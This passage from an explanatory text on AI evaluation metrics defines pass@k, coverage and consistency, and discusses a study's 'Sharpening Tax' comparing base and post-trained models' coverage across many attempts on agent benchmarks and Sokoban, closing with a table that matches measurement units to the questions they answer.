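The units above don't distinguish between a model that has learned to solve new problems and one that solves the same problems more often. To test this, researchers give the model many attempts at each task. If it succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A task solved in two of ten attempts has a pass@5 of 78%. The average of pass@k over all tasks is called coverage.

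Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three agent benchmarks, with 128 attempts at each task. These are the results for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on the simulated shop WebShop:

| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
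| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The post-trained model was better on the first attempt, but the base model overtook it after about three. Post-training had made the model succeed reliably on many tasks but much less often on others. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore above 1 with one attempt and below 1 with 128. The 4-billion-parameter base model didn't catch up with its post-trained version within 128 attempts. In Shen and colleagues' chess models, reinforcement learning similarly helped far more on the first attempt than across sixteen attempts.

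Oh and colleagues summarise the effect in one number. They first measure how much a model benefits from retries:

S(K) = [1/(K − 1)] · Σ (pass@K − pass@k)/(1 − pass@1), with the sum over k from 1 to K − 1.

The Sharpening Tax is S(K) for the base model minus S(K) for the post-trained one. At 128 attempts it was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark. It was often negative for the smallest models at eight or fewer attempts.

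A positive tax doesn't prove that the model lost coverage. Suppose a base model's success rate rises from 20% with one attempt to 36% with two, and the post-trained model's rises from 50% to 55%. With K = 2, S is 0.2 for the base model and 0.1 for the post-trained model, so the tax is 0.1, although post-training improved both scores. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the tax can reflect faster success as well as lost coverage. The coverage curves are better evidence of whether more problems have become solvable.

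Because coverage is an average, even those curves could hide that the post-trained model solves some tasks the base model never solved but fails others that the base model did solve. Only a task-by-task comparison would reveal this. Whether a task counts as "never solved" also depends on the number of attempts. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt fails all 128 attempts 88% of the time.

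Oh and colleagues also gave the base models a simple prompt and more forgiving software for calling tools, which raised average coverage over 32 attempts on one benchmark from 15% to 49%. They didn't use this setup for the post-trained models because it lowered those models' scores. They also turned off extended thinking, so the results don't show what reasoning models can achieve with it.

Some of the lost coverage seems avoidable. When Oh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the puzzle game Sokoban, ordinary reinforcement learning raised first-attempt success from 21% to 47% but lowered coverage over 128 attempts from 77% to 55%. They then changed the training to make the model's attempts more random on puzzles it kept failing and less random on those it had mastered. This raised first-attempt success to 61% and brought coverage back up to 70%.

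Coverage matters most when the attempts are easy to check. A customer who gets only one answer needs consistency instead, which Oh and colleagues measure as the chance that all k attempts succeed.

The table matches each unit to the question it suits, with CEG and the related equivalent FLOPs for comparison.

| Unit | Question |
|---|---|
| Percentage points | How many more of these tasks will the system get right? |
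| Share of errors removed | How many fewer mistakes will people have to correct? |
| Change in log-odds | How much have the odds of success changed, including on very easy or very hard tests? |
| Index points | How large is the improvement compared with the gaps between known models? |
| Ratio of time horizons | How much longer a task can the system finish? |
| Months of progress | How soon would ordinary progress bring the same improvement? |
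| Price at a fixed score | Does the enhancement make this level of performance cheaper? |
| Expenditure horizon | Up to what budget is the agent better value than human experts? |
| Share of a reference gain | How close does a new technique come to one that already works? |
| Coverage | How many problems can the system solve if something checks many attempts? |
| Consistency | How often will every attempt succeed? |
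| CEG or equivalent FLOPs | How much pretraining would bring the same score? |
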